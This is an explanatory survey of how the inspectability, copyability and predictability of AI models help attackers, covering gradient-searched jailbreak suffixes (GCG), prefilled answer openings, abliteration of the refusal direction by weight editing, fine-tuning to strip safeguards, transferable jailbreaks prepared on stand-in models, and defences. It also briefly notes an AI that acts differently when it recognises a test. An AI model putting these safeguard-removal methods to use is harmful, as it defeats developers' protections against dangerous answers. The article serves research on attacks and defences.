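# When being legible makes an AI system easier to exploit, extort or manipulate

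## What does it mean for an AI system to be legible, and to whom?

An AI system is legible to the extent that others can inspect it, copy it or predict what it will do. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists of a very large file of numbers and the code that runs it. Anyone who has both can look inside, run a copy on another machine, or put the copy in a made-up situation and watch how it behaves, which nobody can do to a person. Auditors and regulators want this access so that they can find faults before a system does harm, but it also helps people who want to misuse the system, trick it or bargain against it. Work on the subject comes from computer security, AI auditing and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

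Researchers in robot planning use "legible" more narrowly, for behaviour that reveals the robot's goal. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish this from predictability. A legible plan leaves an onlooker with few possible goals, while a predictable plan leaves an onlooker who already knows the goal with few possible routes. They treat hiding a goal as the reverse of the same problem, since a robot can also choose the path consistent with the most goals. In the simplest version, the onlooker sees only the robot's movements. With software, the onlooker may also have the program, so "legible" has to cover more than behaviour.

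### Reading, copying and predicting

An AI system is inspectable if an outsider can read its parts, copyable if it can be run elsewhere, out of its owner's sight, and predictable if an outsider can foresee its choices. A system can have one of these properties without the others, so someone who can read a system can't necessarily copy it or predict what it will do.

An auditor, for instance, can inspect a model without being able to copy it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly, for example through the developer's servers, but cannot take the model's weights away.

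A system that others can read and copy can still be unpredictable. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by drawing each move from its own random number generator. An opponent who studies the robot learns only that each move comes up a third of the time. But if the owner instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, an opponent who reads the chosen robot learns its exact move. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) cites ARMOR, a system at Los Angeles International Airport based on a model in which the defender commits to a set of odds and the attacker does the best he can against them. The defender can make these odds public as long as each day's draw stays secret.

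A language model's exact output can be hard to predict even when its settings remove deliberate randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which the open model Qwen3-235B was given the same request, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times. The model was set to always choose the most probable next token (a word or a piece of one), yet it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The variation came from the server's workload. The number of requests the machine processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and because it rounds at each step, a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally, that changes which of two almost equally probable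 tokens ranks first. When the company rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model. Someone with the weights can therefore probably predict the gist of an answer even where the wording varies, and the developer can choose to remove the variation.

People can also predict an AI system's behavior without inspecting its internals. In February 2026, Anthropic released a system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for its model Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported figures from the card showing that a prompt injection attack, which plants instructions in material the model processes, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Someone who has never seen the model's weights can use that result to predict with some confidence that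 the next attempt would also fail.

### What there is to read

The weights are the numbers that training has fixed, billions of them in a large model. To produce text, the computer turns the prompt into lists of numbers and passes these through layer after layer of arithmetic with the weights. The intermediate results are the activations; they change with every prompt while the weights stay the same. At the end comes a score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

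p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Gradients can also be read, though the computer has to calculate them on request. A gradient is a list of slopes showing how much a quantity, such as the probability of a particular answer, would rise or fall with a small change in each number in the calculation. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights in training, and an attacker can use them to adjust the prompt.

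The other parts of the system are closer to ordinary text. The system prompt holds the developer's instructions, which come before the user's words and are usually hidden from the user. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the user may see all of it, a summary or none of it. Code around the model connects it to tools and documents and filters its inputs and outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this code can change a system's performance considerably while the model stays the same.

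An agent's decision procedure is the rule it uses to turn its situation into a choice. In a simple trading program, that rule may be a few readable lines of code, but nobody wrote down the rule a language model follows. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, suggest treating the model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings. On that view, someone who has the weights but not the initial prompt has an incomplete copy. Even someone with a complete copy would still have to interpret billions of numbers to work out the rule.

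### From black-box to white-box access

AI auditors classify access to a system using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or training loss (a measure of the model's error). White-box access means having the weights, so the auditor can compute gradients, read activations and alter the model. The table follows Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques.

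| Access | What the reader has | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests, attacks written by hand, automated trial and error, attacks prepared on a stand-in model |
| Grey-box | Some internal signal as well | Searches that follow the token probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any calculation on the model, but no copy | Attacks that use gradients, study of the activations, fine-tuning |
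| White-box | The weights | Copying |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, internal test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the system |

A stand-in model is one that the attacker holds and uses to prepare attacks on another model. An attack prepared this way transfers if it works on its real target. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, which can bring out abilities that the model normally does not show. Outside-the-box access supplements the other kinds of access, since a person may have the documents without the model, or the model without the documents.

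Moving from black-box to grey-box access saves an outsider a great deal of work. Suppose a model gives a certain token a probability of one in 10,000. An outsider who can only sample outputs would need about 10,000 queries to see that token once. If the interface returns the full list of probabilities, one query shows the token's probability, and a second shows whether a change of wording raised or lowered it. Charnock and colleagues value this information because it lets evaluators estimate a model's tendencies directly instead of by sampling, but they warn that it can also reveal details of the model's architecture.

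Researchers define "grey-box" access differently. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, while Casper and colleagues exclude it from every level below de facto white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for an investigator who has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but neither the weights nor the training data. A claim that someone attacked or audited a model "with grey-box access" therefore means little unless it specifies what that person could see and do.

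### What a copy is worth

In the table, white-box and de facto white-box access differ only in whether the user has a copy of the system. A copy helps even an attacker who understands nothing about its internals.

An attacker with a copy of a model can try an approach, see it fail, restore the copy to its starting state and try again with one word changed. The copy keeps no memory of the failure, whereas a swindler gets few tries at a person, who remembers the first approach, grows suspicious and may warn others. The developer cannot see the attempts on the copy because no request reaches its servers, and it cannot limit their number or take the copy back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, states that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

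In figures VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, repeated attempts made prompt injection much more likely to succeed. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% by then. If each attempt had carried an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The slower rise suggests that in some cases the attack succeeds within a few attempts, while in others it keeps failing. A developer can notice and respond to 200 attempts on a live service, but attempts on a private copy of the model leave the developer no trail.

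A copy of an AI system's planning program can also reveal a goal the system is trying to hide. For example, a robot might follow an ambiguous path so that an onlooker cannot tell which of three places it is heading for. If the onlooker has the robot's planning program, she can run it with each of the three goals and see which run reproduces the path she observed. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore call a plan secure only if the program produces the same observable behaviour whichever of the goals it starts with, which is a much harder standard to meet than looking ambiguous from outside.

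Rehearsal depends on the copy behaving in the test as the original would in a real encounter, which it may not do. Kovarik and colleagues assume that an agent in a good enough simulation cannot tell it from reality, but they concede that this assumption can be problematic. An agent that could recognise a rehearsal might behave differently in it, which would mislead the attacker about how the original would act.

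### Who is reading

The same information about an AI system serves different purposes for different people. A user asks the system for help and sees its answers. An adversary wants it to do something that its developer or user would object to. A trading partner, on the other side of a deal, wants to learn whether the system will keep its agreements or how much it will concede. An overseer, who may be the developer, an auditor, a regulator or an outside researcher, has a legitimate role in checking the system.

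The trading partner is the least familiar of these. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents could base their actions on one another's source code, which would allow forms of commitment and coordination that humans do not have. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of such interactions open-source game theory. They note that institutions already interact in a similar way, as when one company reads another's bylaws.

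Those with the best claim to inspect an AI system often have only limited access to it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes typical cases in which the model's owner has white-box access, while the regulator or response team that arrives after an accident has only black-box access unless the owner cooperates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. Meanwhile, some developers publish their models' weights; *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) names Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek. An adversary can see more of one of these models than most outside auditors can see of a closed one. Limited access can still be useful, however, since that paper also observes that outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that controlled tests miss.

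Charnock and colleagues also worry that an auditor might leak or deliberately misuse what she has learned about a model's weak points. It helps to ask what permissions each reader has, as with a computer file. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) does this explicitly. The human in its model may read the AI's source code and copy its strategy but may not modify anything, and he then picks the reply that serves him best.

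### Being read as moving first

Game theorists call that reply a best response, the choice that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other player does. When each player's choice is a best response to the other's, the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player gains by changing their choice alone. In many games, both sides choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits to a choice first, and the other sees it and responds.

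An agent that others can read in effect moves first, even if it acts at the same time as them or later. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves a version of this. If a subsidy more than covers one player's cost of simulating the other, that player will always simulate, and the game becomes one where the simulated player moves first. The paper includes a small game that shows what can follow. In each cell, the reader's payoff comes first and the readable agent's second.

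| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reader plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Reader plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the reader can't see the agent's program, the agent does better with Left whatever the reader does (3 rather than 2 if the reader plays Up, 1 rather than 0 if the reader plays Down). The reader's best response to Left is Down, so the only Nash equilibrium is Down and Left, which gives the reader 2 and the agent 1. Now suppose the reader can look at the program before choosing, and the agent's designer knows this. A program that plays Left still gets 1, because the reader responds with Down, but one that plays Right gets 2, because the reader prefers 1 to 0 and responds with Up. The designer therefore writes a program that plays Right, and the reader gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got without being able to look.

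In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player whose opponent knows their next move loses every round. Kovařík and colleagues show that in any zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the simulator. Whether being legible harms an agent therefore depends on the game as well as on who is reading the agent.

### A proposal from 2019

In October 2019 a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, suggested classifying the weaknesses that advanced AI systems might have because they are potentially open-source and more transparent to adversaries. The commenter admitted the idea was half-formed and named four candidates: adversarial examples, open-source game theory, Dutch books and "weird threats" that humans do not face. An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, to make a model go wrong. A Dutch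 book is a set of bets that the victim finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. The commenter proposed arranging such problems along a spectrum from "extreme black box" to "extreme white box", with milestones in between.

Attacks differ in the kind of legibility they exploit, and these kinds don't all fit on a single scale from black-box to white-box access. Adversarial examples are easiest to find with white-box access, because the attacker can then compute gradients. A Dutch book requires only knowledge of the victim's preferences, which an outsider may be able to learn by asking questions. For threats, the relevant property is how well the threatener can predict the victim's response, by whatever means. Someone who can simulate the victim, for example, can find out beforehand which threats would work.

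The same commenter also suggested that each level of transparency might have its own game theory. One of these would cover agents that can work out why another agent made a decision as well as what it decided. Running a copy of an agent doesn't directly show why it made a choice, so someone has to read its internal parts to find the reasons.

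## What can an attacker do with the weights that queries alone do not allow?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who can send a chatbot a message can try to get past the refusal by rewording the request. Someone with the weights can also calculate which rewording would help most, write the beginning of the model's answer, or edit the model so that it stops refusing. Researchers usually score such attacks by their success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

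### Searching with gradients

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which later studies still use as the standard gradient attack. It adds a suffix, a short string of tokens, to the end of a harmful request. The aim is a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help, because a model that begins that way usually carries on. The search tries to minimise the loss

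L(x) = −log p(y* | x) = −Σ_i log p(y*_i | x, y*_1, …, y*_{i−1}),

where x is the whole prompt, suffix included, and y* is the opening the attacker wants. The loss is zero if the model is certain to open that way, and it rises as the opening becomes less probable. Zou and colleagues considered other targets. A complete harmful answer would tie the search to one wording among many, while a single word of agreement might yield a suffix that merely changes the subject.

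With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so GCG changes one token at a time. There are still 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps at each step, and measuring the effect of each one takes a run of the model. The gradient makes most of these runs unnecessary. One backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs, estimates the effect of all 640,000 swaps on the loss. The program keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, draws 512 swaps at random from those 5,120, runs the model on each, and adopts the one with the lowest loss. It has to run the model because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a larger one. Over the 500 steps that Zou and colleagues used, the program tests 256,000 swaps instead of 320 million.

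An attacker who sees only token probabilities learns the effect of one swap per query. An attacker who sees only text gets a refusal both before and after the swap, and can't tell whether the swap made the model more likely to comply.

GCG succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, and on 56% of requests to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests at once. It then worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Gradients alone were not enough. AutoPrompt, an older method that fixes which position to change before testing any swaps, reached only 35% on Llama 2 in the same test, and two other gradient methods reached 1% or less. Some GCG suffixes also worked on closed models, whose gradients the attackers could not compute.

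### Larger models and the cost of an attack

GCG has succeeded less often in tests on larger models, though it isn't clear how much of the decline is due to size. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge the answers and found success rates of 63% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters (weights), 40% on one with 1 billion and 4% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion. But the three models came from different developers, and the search tested only 20,000 swaps, about 8% of the number in the original experiments. The success rate also depends on how answers are judged. Many GCG studies count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and by that standard the smallest model's rate rises from 63% to 93%.

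*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared models from one family, Qwen2.5, and measured the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. It compared GCG with templates, which are ready-made disguises, such as role-play, that require only black-box access. The table gives the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which each attack had succeeded on half the requests, and the success rate after ten steps.

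| Model size | GCG: computation | GCG: success | Templates: computation | Templates: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, mostly because a larger model takes more compute to run. Under the paper's formula, the compute for a GCG step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the largest model has about 15 times as many as the smallest. Even for the largest model, the compute needed is modest. A run over 200 requests took between three and ten hours on a single graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request.

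The templates beat GCG at every model size. On the largest model, they succeeded more often with about one-seventeenth of the computation, so an attacker with the weights would have done better to ignore the gradients and disguise the request with a template, which works through any chat window. But GCG ran for only ten steps, and the templates' advantage does not hold for every model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on a standard set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B 34.5% of the time, while jailbreaks written by people succeeded 0.1% of the time.

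Safety training can make a model harder to trick with ordinary language but easier to attack with gradients. After ten steps of GCG, a gradient-based attack, Qwen3-4B had answered 36% of harmful requests, while a version with additional safety training had answered 67%. The second version resisted template attacks slightly better than the first. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which were attacks in natural language, unlike the token strings GCG finds.

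### Running the model on the attacker's own machine

GCG has to produce real tokens because its suffix is meant to be typed into a chat. An attacker who runs the model can instead work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that replace the tokens before the first layer. The attacker can adjust these numbers directly, following the gradient in small steps, which avoids the hardest part of the search. PEZ, one of the methods Zou and colleagues tested, searches among embeddings and then rounds the result to real tokens. It failed to make Vicuna produce any of 100 exact harmful strings, while GCG succeeded with 88, which suggests that rounding loses much of what the search finds. But adjusted embeddings don't correspond to any text, so an attacker can't send them to a model that accepts only text.

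Prefilling is simpler still. Because a language model chooses each token in light of the text so far, someone who controls the program can insert the first k tokens of the answer, ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, and let the model continue:

y_{k+1} ~ P(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k).

GCG uses hundreds of thousands of runs to make an agreeable opening probable, while prefilling writes that opening directly into the answer. Prefilling works because safety training often concentrates on the start of the answer, where it makes a refusal the most probable continuation. Once the answer has an agreeable opening, a refusal becomes less likely.

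*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 50 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It used 179 requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as successful only if two automated judges both rated the answer as seriously harmful. An attacker who could try every opening would have succeeded on nearly 100% of requests with most of the recent large models, and on 75% with the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

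Repeated attempts explain part of this. Each kind of opening came in five versions, so the attacker had 115 tries per request. When Struppek and colleagues made the same number of tries without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 still produced a harmful answer to 83% of requests. Other models, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, refused far more consistently until the attacker used prefilling. The wording of the opening also made a large difference. Across six models, a general phrase of agreement succeeded 20% of the time on average, while the best kind of opening succeeded 74% of the time.

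Models that reason before answering are harder to attack, but Struppek and colleagues found ways around this. When they prefilled the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, they succeeded on only 25% of requests. Skipping the reasoning raised this to at least 99%, but lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by between 10 and 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. An opening tailored to the model succeeded on 92% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 5 points. They designed it by studying the model's answers to other requests, which they could have done without the weights. They did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and their requests called for knowledge more than for difficult reasoning.

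Some companies offer prefilling through their own interfaces, so the attack is not limited to open models. A company can withdraw the feature from its interface, but nobody can withdraw it from a downloaded copy of a model.

An attacker who has the weights can change them by fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data can bring out harmful behaviour. They argue that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make the work burdensome. Several studies have also removed safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services their developers sell, but those developers can inspect the training data and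 refuse the job.

Many closed models also depend on filters that block dangerous requests and answers. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them out, along with the developer's system prompt. Arditi and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 23% of the time with the model's standard system prompt and 80% of the time without it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

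### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues based that attack on a discovery about what happens inside the model. A token's activations at a given layer form a list of several thousand numbers, which one can treat as a position in a space with that many dimensions. The researchers ran each model on harmful and on harmless requests and calculated the average position for each group, μ_harmful and μ_harmless. The difference,

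r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

is an arrow pointing from one average to the other. If r̂ is that arrow scaled to length one, then r̂ᵀx measures how far an activation x extends along it, and

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

removes that part of x and leaves the rest alone.

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this one direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Together, these results suggest that the direction helps cause refusal and doesn't just accompany it.

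An attacker can also make the removal permanent by editing the weights. Each layer adds its results to a running total, so the attacker replaces every weight matrix W that contributes to the total with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, where r̂ is the unit vector along the refusal direction. No layer can then write anything along that direction. This edit, called abliteration, needs neither gradients nor examples of harmful answers. On Qwen 7B it succeeded on 79% of requests, about the same as GCG, but GCG needs a new search for each request, while the edit is made once and applies to all of them.

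The researchers needed access to the activations to find the direction, and to the weights to make the edit permanent. But the idea of looking for a direction came from interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations represent. In this case interpretability plainly helped attackers by giving them a cheaper method than fine-tuning. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar knowledge to prompts. Its method identifies regions of activation space associated with refusing and with accepting, then searches for wording that moves the model from the refusal region to the acceptance region.

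The attack relies on a fairly crude understanding of refusal, which later work has found incomplete. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond its abilities. The directions differed considerably, but adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined about 30–50% of the requests that were unanswerable for other reasons, but those refusals don't matter to an attacker who only wants harmful requests answered.

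### Do newer models resist the edit?

If refusal in newer models depended on more than one direction, removing one would no longer be enough. The developer of an open-source tool for removing refusals has claimed that older methods increasingly fail on recent models, and proposed a replacement called Arbitrary-Rank Ablation. It uses numerical optimisation to adjust the weights until the model's internal results for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, without looking for a direction.

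In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested the claim on older and newer models from four families. The table shows the percentage of 972 harmful requests that each model refused before and after editing. For the direction-based edits, it shows results for the most effective of the three that Young tried on all these models.

| Model | Before editing | Best direction-based edit | Arbitrary-Rank Ablation |
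|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90 | 14 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88 | 45 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89 | 40 | 1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83 | 4 | 13 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84 | 42 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 56 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 74 | 4 | 4 |

The newer OLMo model resists direction-based edits much better than its predecessor. The newer Qwen model resists optimisation better than its predecessor, while the newer Gemma model has almost no resistance to it. Young concludes that resistance depends on the model, the method and the attacker's budget, not simply on the model's age. Most figures come from single runs, and repeated runs on smaller models often differed by several percentage points, so small gaps in the table mean little.

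An attacker can try every method and keep the best result. Measured that way, none of the newer models refused more than 14% of the requests. Even this may overstate their resistance, because members of the public had already posted edited versions of two of the models, and Young found that the edited Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests and the edited Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%.

Understanding how a model represents refusal matters less in these results than it did in 2024. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation makes no assumptions about that representation. It needs the weights, two sets of requests and some computing time. It worked better than theory-based methods on the newer Gemma and OLMo models, but a theory-based method still worked better on the newer Qwen model.

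### Training against the attack

Developers have the same gradients as attackers and have them earlier. In adversarial training, a developer computes an attack on the model, trains the model to refuse despite it, then repeats the process on the retrained model. The attack can be a change to the prompt, a disturbance of the activations or the removal of the refusal direction. Zou and colleagues doubted that this would solve the problem. They observed that computer vision researchers had worked on the problem for a decade, but developers almost never used such defences because they were slow, made the model less accurate and usually stopped only a narrow range of attacks.

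Some training methods have made models more resistant to abliteration in tests. Young cites a study in which adversarial training reduced the attack's success on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes training models to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more of the answer. When the researchers removed the refusal direction, ordinary models' refusal rates fell by 70–80 percentage points, while models with this training still refused over 90% of the time. The attack also made the models with this training less coherent, which might suit a developer who wants tampered copies to be useless.

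Such results often look weaker in independent tests. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences against five attacks on eight models. A classifier scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. With no defence, removing the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B produced an average harm score of 0.80. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training, reduced it to 0.61. ReFAT, which trains the model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is missing, reduced it only to 0.73 and made the model more vulnerable to prefilling than it was with no defence.

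A low harm score can also be misleading, because a model too damaged to answer properly would score low too. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) describes AMRA, a defence that disguises the refusal direction, and reports strong protection on Gemma-2-9B. In tests by Brugere and colleagues, AMRA lowered the harm score on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.04, but only 53% of the model's answers addressed the question. When asked how to make a realistic replica of a document for a prank, the defended model started writing a document and then began repeating itself.

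INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, is aimed at the calculation the attacker has to do. To find the refusal direction, an attacker needs harmful and harmless requests to produce different activations. The distance between the two groups along that direction, relative to their spread, is

d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless),

where m is each group's average and v its variance. INSEP trains the model to make d small while keeping its usual refusals and answers. Subtracting one average from the other then tells an attacker little about refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B this reduced the harm score after direction removal from 0.80 to 0.05. Against an automated search for the most effective edit, it reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.17, while the next-best defence that left the model usable managed 0.60.

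Here understanding the attack helped the defenders, so interpretability can help them as well as attackers. But the comparison comes from the designers of the winning method, who left out two important tests. They did not fine-tune the defended models or try an attacker who uses gradients to find a new direction after the defence is in place. The second omission matters because a developer has to choose a defence before publishing the weights, and attackers can then study the result for as long as they like. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* also raises a doubt about defences that hide a direction, since an attack that doesn't estimate the direction may not be affected.

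A defence against one kind of tampering may not protect against another. Some developers have tried to make models resistant to harmful fine-tuning, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that these models remain vulnerable to abliteration and prefilling, which bring out what a model already knows without fine-tuning it. Young cites a test on Llama-3.1-8B in which abliteration succeeded 79–98% of the time against such defences and 99% of the time without them. Claims for different defences are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which runs nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, reports that researchers have used different attacks, assumptions and measures, and calls the result a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation.

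### Leaving the knowledge out

Attacks on refusal expose abilities that the model already has. In one study that Young cites, removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The model became more willing to comply but not much more capable. An attacker would gain much less by removing refusals from a model that had never learned the dangerous material.

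Some developers therefore filter the training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that in several studies this substantially reduced what models knew about biological threats and made it harder to teach them harmful behaviour afterwards from a few examples. One filtering system used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. However, researchers who tried one version of filtering on gpt-oss found it ineffective, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suspect the details of the method matter. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes the results hard to compare.

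Filtering seems most durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It is less effective against simple tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can easily relearn, and it has also failed for some narrow scientific topics. An attacker who has the missing documents can still train the model on them, although that attacker already has much of what the model would have supplied. Skills with both harmful and legitimate uses are the hardest to handle. A model that has learned nothing about breaking into computers may not be much help in defending them, and researchers don't yet know whether filtering can remove the attacking skill and keep the defensive one.

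## How far does keeping a model closed protect it?

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders can't edit away its refusals. Many developers also keep other details secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which leaves out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and the "safety implications of large-scale models". The safety argument assumes that attackers need this information, but they may be able to succeed without it by preparing the attack on another model, using numbers that the developer's interface returns, or sending prompts until one works.

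### Preparing the attack on another model

Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that some suffixes computed on open models also worked on closed ones, although the models shared no weights. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this happens because models trained on similar text learn to respond to it in similar ways, even if the numbers inside them have little in common. An attack that changes the text can therefore transfer, while one that changes the activations usually can't.

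They prove this for a simple case. Take a model whose output is

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the list of H activations that the input x produces and w is a list of weights. A second model has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q cancels out in the product, so both models give the same output for every input, and an altered input that fools one always fools the other. Now suppose the attacker adds a disturbance δ to the activations instead. This shifts the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which is usually a different amount. If Q is a random rotation, the second shift is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. For the disturbance that works best on the first model, the shift in the second averages about √(2/πH) times as much. With 4,096 activations, that is just over 1%.

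Real models differ by more than a rotation, but experiments gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues optimised embeddings against one language model and fed them to other models with embeddings of the same size. They almost never produced more harmful answers in those models. The same kind of attack transferred among 13 versions of a small Llama model, fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. These versions' activations pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9, against less than 0.05 for models developed independently). This suggests that a company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result closed gains less from secrecy, because attackers can develop their attacks on the original.

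Text attacks transferred much better, though not reliably. Suffixes computed on two models that accept both text and images worked up to 100% of the time on some of 14 similar models and never on others.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what predicts whether a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each from 20 open models. They measured the similarity of two models by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations, then calculating how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. In the most similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted well whether it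 would work on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred strongly between some dissimilar models, so low similarity doesn't guarantee protection.

An attacker can also make a stand-in more similar to its target. Angell and colleagues trained stand-ins on their targets' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in each stand-in's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. With Gemma-2 27B as the target and Qwen2.5 14B as the stand-in, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the stand-in became more effective on the target, and so did GCG suffixes computed on the stand-in. The attacker sends the target only harmless instructions while preparing the attack, so a developer who watches for harmful requests would see none. However, the targets were open models, and the effect may be smaller on a much larger closed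 one.

### Working backwards from the answer

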